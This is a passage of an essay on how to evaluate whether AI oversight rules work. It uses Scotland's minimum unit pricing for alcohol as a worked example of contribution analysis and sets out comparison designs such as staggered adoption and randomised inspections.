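Effects can also feed back on the people who make the rules. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes institutions that treat human deliberation as a delay to avoid, bypass it, lose their experts and then cannot afford to rebuild what they had. In Sahoo's simulations the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards such as ways to contest decisions. These figures come from the model's assumptions rather than observed institutions, so they are not a forecast, but they illustrate how a rule could work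 as intended and still only delay the loss.

Sahoo also expects people to notice the loss only once it is irreversible. If that is right, an evaluator who waited for the final outcome would report too late to help. She would have to rely on earlier signs, such as whether an agency can still process claims without its software.

### The complexity objection

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that most AI regulation wrongly assumes stable, linear chains of cause and effect. Firms adapt to rules, and harm moves to places that regulators watch less closely. Some harm is also emergent, meaning it arises from how parts of a system interact, even if none of them is faulty. Compliance can therefore rise while harm continues elsewhere. A companion paper, *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025), adds that firms restructure their decision processes to stay outside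 a rule's thresholds.

A theory of change can include such effects. The evaluator can turn a feedback loop into an ordinary causal chain by dating its steps. For example, officers who rely on AI get less practice in 2028 and catch fewer errors in 2029. Their managers conclude in 2030 that review is a waste of money and cut it, which leaves officers with even less practice. The evaluator can test each step and revise the theory if one fails. Paz also recommends causal models, along with simulations of how firms might respond and regular revision of policies.

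The objection still has some force, because an evaluator can test only the loops and escape routes that somebody has thought of. But Paz has not shown how much harm goes undetected as a result. The data in the companion paper come from Paz's study of why students drop out of university engineering programmes, and Paz accepts that AI rules are too new, and the data on them too fragmented, for a comparable study.

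### Scotland's minimum price for alcohol

Scotland has evaluated a law that covered everyone at once. Since 1 May 2018, licensed shops and bars there have had to charge a minimum price for alcohol, at first 50 pence per unit (10 ml of pure alcohol). Public Health Scotland's *Evaluating the impact of minimum unit pricing for alcohol in Scotland* (2023) brings together 40 publications on the law, and its four conditions for claiming a contribution closely resemble Mayne's.

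In the theory of change, sellers comply, cheap strong drinks become more expensive, people drink less, and alcohol harms fewer of them. The evaluators added other possible effects, such as drinkers switching to illegal drugs or spending less on other things. They also allowed for the possibility that social norms and drinking affect each other, although they found little research on norms.

| Link | Finding |
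|---|---|
| Sellers comply | Sales below 50p per unit largely disappeared |
| Prices rise | The average shop price per unit rose by 5% to 8.3% relative to areas without the law |
| People buy less | After three years, sales were 3% lower than expected without the law. In one study, the 5% of households that bought the most cut their purchases by 14.8% |
| Fewer people die | Deaths caused wholly by alcohol were 13.4% lower than expected |

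In a letter to the Scottish Parliament, Shivaji (2024), a doctor at Public Health Scotland, reports that sales fell by 1.1% in Scotland while they rose by 2.4% in England and Wales. A before-and-after study of Scotland alone would have found little more than a third of the estimated effect.

The figure for deaths comes from *Evaluating the impact of alcohol minimum unit pricing on deaths and hospitalisations* (Wyper, Mackay and colleagues, 2023). The researchers modelled monthly death rates from 2012 to the end of 2020, allowed for trends and seasons, and used England's rates to estimate what would have happened in Scotland without the law. The 13.4% reduction (95% confidence interval 8.3% to 18.4%) amounts to about 156 fewer deaths a year. Hospital admissions fell by an estimated 4.1%, but the confidence interval included a small rise.

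Wyper and colleagues then checked their result in two ways. When they assumed the law had started six months early, the estimated effect on deaths fell to 2.1% and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When they replaced England as the comparison with either of two northern English regions, or with Scottish deaths from diseases that alcohol prices should not affect, the estimate stayed between 13.3% and 13.8%.

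The law did not work for everyone. *The impact of Scotland's minimum unit pricing for alcohol policy on people accessing services for alcohol dependence* found that the share of patients whose alcohol cost less than 50p per unit on average fell from 60.6% to 6.3% within nine months, but the patients did not drink significantly less, so the expected step from higher prices to lower consumption failed for this group.

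### The dispute over the deaths

Critics raised several objections to the estimate. The statistician Adam Jacobs, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at alcohol-related deaths and hospitalisations in Scotland*, pointed out that the death rate appeared to rise after the law began. Shivaji replies that alcohol deaths rose across the UK during the pandemic, and rose faster in England. The law could have prevented deaths even though the total went up.

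Velvet Glove Iron Fist (2023), a blog critical of public health policy, calls England an unreliable comparison because alcohol deaths fell sharply in Scotland between 2006 and 2012 but stayed broadly flat in England. Public Health Scotland answers that the two countries followed similar trends from 2012 until the law began. This makes England a reasonable comparison but doesn't guarantee that the trends would have stayed similar without the law.

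Kevin McConway, another statistician quoted by the Science Media Centre, raised a more difficult objection. Earlier research suggested that a change in drinking takes 20 years to have its full effect on most of these chronic diseases. If deaths had already fallen by 13% after 32 months, the eventual fall would be implausibly large. He thought the study might have picked up an earlier change in drinking, though he still considered the law an important possible cause. Wyper and colleagues note that risk rises steeply among the heaviest drinkers, so cutting their consumption could prevent many deaths. This makes a fast effect more plausible but doesn't explain its exact size.

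In his *Letter from Sandesh Gulhane MSP to Sir Robert Chote*, the Conservative politician Sandesh Gulhane complained that ministers were presenting one study's finding as the conclusion of 40. The UK Statistics Authority agreed that only eight of the 40 papers covered health, and only one of those covered deaths and admissions. It found that publicity about the research left out important caveats, but that the final report communicated its findings clearly. Most of the other health studies looked at different outcomes, such as ambulance callouts, so they neither confirm nor refute the fall in deaths. The evidence on prices and sales does make that fall more credible.

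Public Health Scotland also considered other possible causes. To explain the result, another cause had to affect Scotland differently from England and begin at about the same time as the law. A Scottish ban on multi-buy discounts began in 2011, too early to meet the second condition, but the evaluators could not completely rule out differences in alcohol treatment. They had planned to use formal process tracing tests but instead discussed each possible cause in words to avoid jargon. This makes the discussion easier to follow, but readers cannot see exactly how much weight the evaluators gave each piece of evidence.

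### What AI rules lack

The Scottish study supports a claim about the whole country because it counted deaths nationwide. If drinkers had switched to another shop or another drink and kept harming themselves, their deaths would still have been counted. An evaluator who studies only the offices that an AI rule covers would miss any harm that moved elsewhere.

Scotland also had a stronger starting point. The research plan, *Evaluation of Minimum Unit Pricing of Alcohol*, cites consistent earlier evidence that higher prices reduce drinking and harm. Officials had recorded deaths in much the same way in Scotland and England for years. Sales data could show whether sellers obeyed, and English shops could keep selling cheap cider whatever Scotland did. For AI oversight duties, by contrast, several links in the theory look weak, nobody routinely counts the decisions that people influence, and a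 provider may sell the same software on both sides of a border.

The law also required ministers to report on its effects after five years, and it would lapse after six unless the Scottish Parliament voted to keep it. The UK Supreme Court treated these clauses as important when it allowed the law to proceed. In September 2024 the government raised the minimum price to 65p. Such prices must rise with inflation to remain effective, according to *Public health impacts of increasing the minimum unit price for alcohol* (Holmes, Morris and colleagues, 2026). The Sheffield Addictions Research Group's *Natural experimental evaluation of increasing the minimum unit price for alcohol* will study the increase, giving researchers a second chance to test the theory.

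### Ways to bring back a comparison

Legislators and regulators can create comparisons through the way they introduce a rule.

| Design | What it could identify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Different start dates** in different jurisdictions | The rule's effect in the places that adopt it first | Firms may change their products everywhere at once |
| **A threshold** for who is covered | The rule's effect on organisations close to the threshold | Organisations may adjust to stay below it |
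| **Phased enforcement**, with regions in random order | The effect of enforcing the rule, but not of having it | Regions due later may prepare early |
| **Randomised inspections** | The effect of an inspection, and the true rate of compliance | Inspected firms may warn others |

When jurisdictions adopt a rule at different times, evaluators can use the change in the later one, before it adopts the rule, to estimate what would have happened in the earlier one without it. If reviewers' hit rate rises from 40% to 52% in a state with a new duty, and from 40% to 47% in a state without one, the estimated effect is five percentage points. This assumes that both states would have changed by the same amount without the duty. Minimum alcohol pricing allows repeated comparisons because places adopted it at different times. *An evaluation of the impact of a national Minimum Unit Price* lists later adoptions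 in Australia's Northern Territory (2018), Wales (2020) and Ireland (2022).

Evaluators can also use a threshold to measure avoidance. Suppose a rule covers firms with 50 or more employees. Firms with 48 and 52 employees should be similar, so a difference in how they oversee AI is probably due to the rule. If an unusual number of firms have exactly 49, some have probably stayed small to escape it. That makes the comparison less reliable, but the cluster gives a rough measure of how much activity the rule has displaced. New York's hiring law would be hard to study by comparing employers on either side of its threshold, because the threshold depends on how much weight employers choose to give a tool's score.

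A regulator can measure the wider effects of inspections by randomising twice. It could randomly assign regions to have either 10% or 50% of their firms inspected, then pick the firms at random within each region. Comparing uninspected firms in the two groups of regions would show whether heavy inspection makes other firms more careful or drives risky uses towards them. The evaluator should also count decisions in exempt firms, as Scotland counted every death. Larger regions capture more of the movement between firms, but there are fewer of them to compare. An EU evaluation could compare many thousands of firms but only 27 member states.

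### How much evidence should come first?

These designs take years, and researchers disagree about what governments should do in the meantime. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025) argues that scientific evidence should inform AI policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence, for example through more transparency from companies and legal protection for outside researchers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks, and notes that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries demanded more evidence to delay regulation. It argues that AI regulation should first aim to help people identify and study the risks.

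Both groups therefore favour rules that produce evidence, and they differ mainly over how heavily to weigh its absence. That depends partly on what is at stake. If a rule costs £10 million and would prevent a loss of £100 million, a legislature needs to be only 10% confident that it works. If the loss would be irreversible, the legislature can justify acting on even less evidence. But it must also count any harm the rule does, since an ineffective human check can add errors or make a bad system look safe.

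Scotland adopted the law before anyone could know its effects there, and made its survival depend on a later vote. That may be the wrong default for a rule meant to prevent slow, irreversible losses, because the rule could expire before its benefits became measurable. A legislature could instead require evaluation without automatic expiry.

### The strongest claim available

Suppose an evaluator had followed the AI Act's oversight duty for several years, tested each link, examined rival causes and counted decisions that moved to exempt systems. If the results were favourable, she could write:

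*"Between 2028 and 2032, the oversight duty was one of the reasons why people in the EU lost less influence over hiring and lending decisions than they would have lost without it, even after we counted decisions that moved to exempt systems."*

The claim can be true even if influence declines overall, just as Scotland's law could save lives while deaths rose. To support the words "than they would have lost without it", evaluators need a credible comparison or strong evidence against the rival causes. To support "people in the EU", they need a sample that represents all the hiring and lending decisions there, including those the duty does not cover.

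An evaluator whose findings cover only hiring and lending decisions could not extend her conclusion to the whole economy. To do that, she would also need evidence about who decides what firms invest in, which jobs they automate and what laws they lobby for. Favourable findings about several other rules would not supply this evidence if none of those rules covered investment, automation or lobbying decisions.
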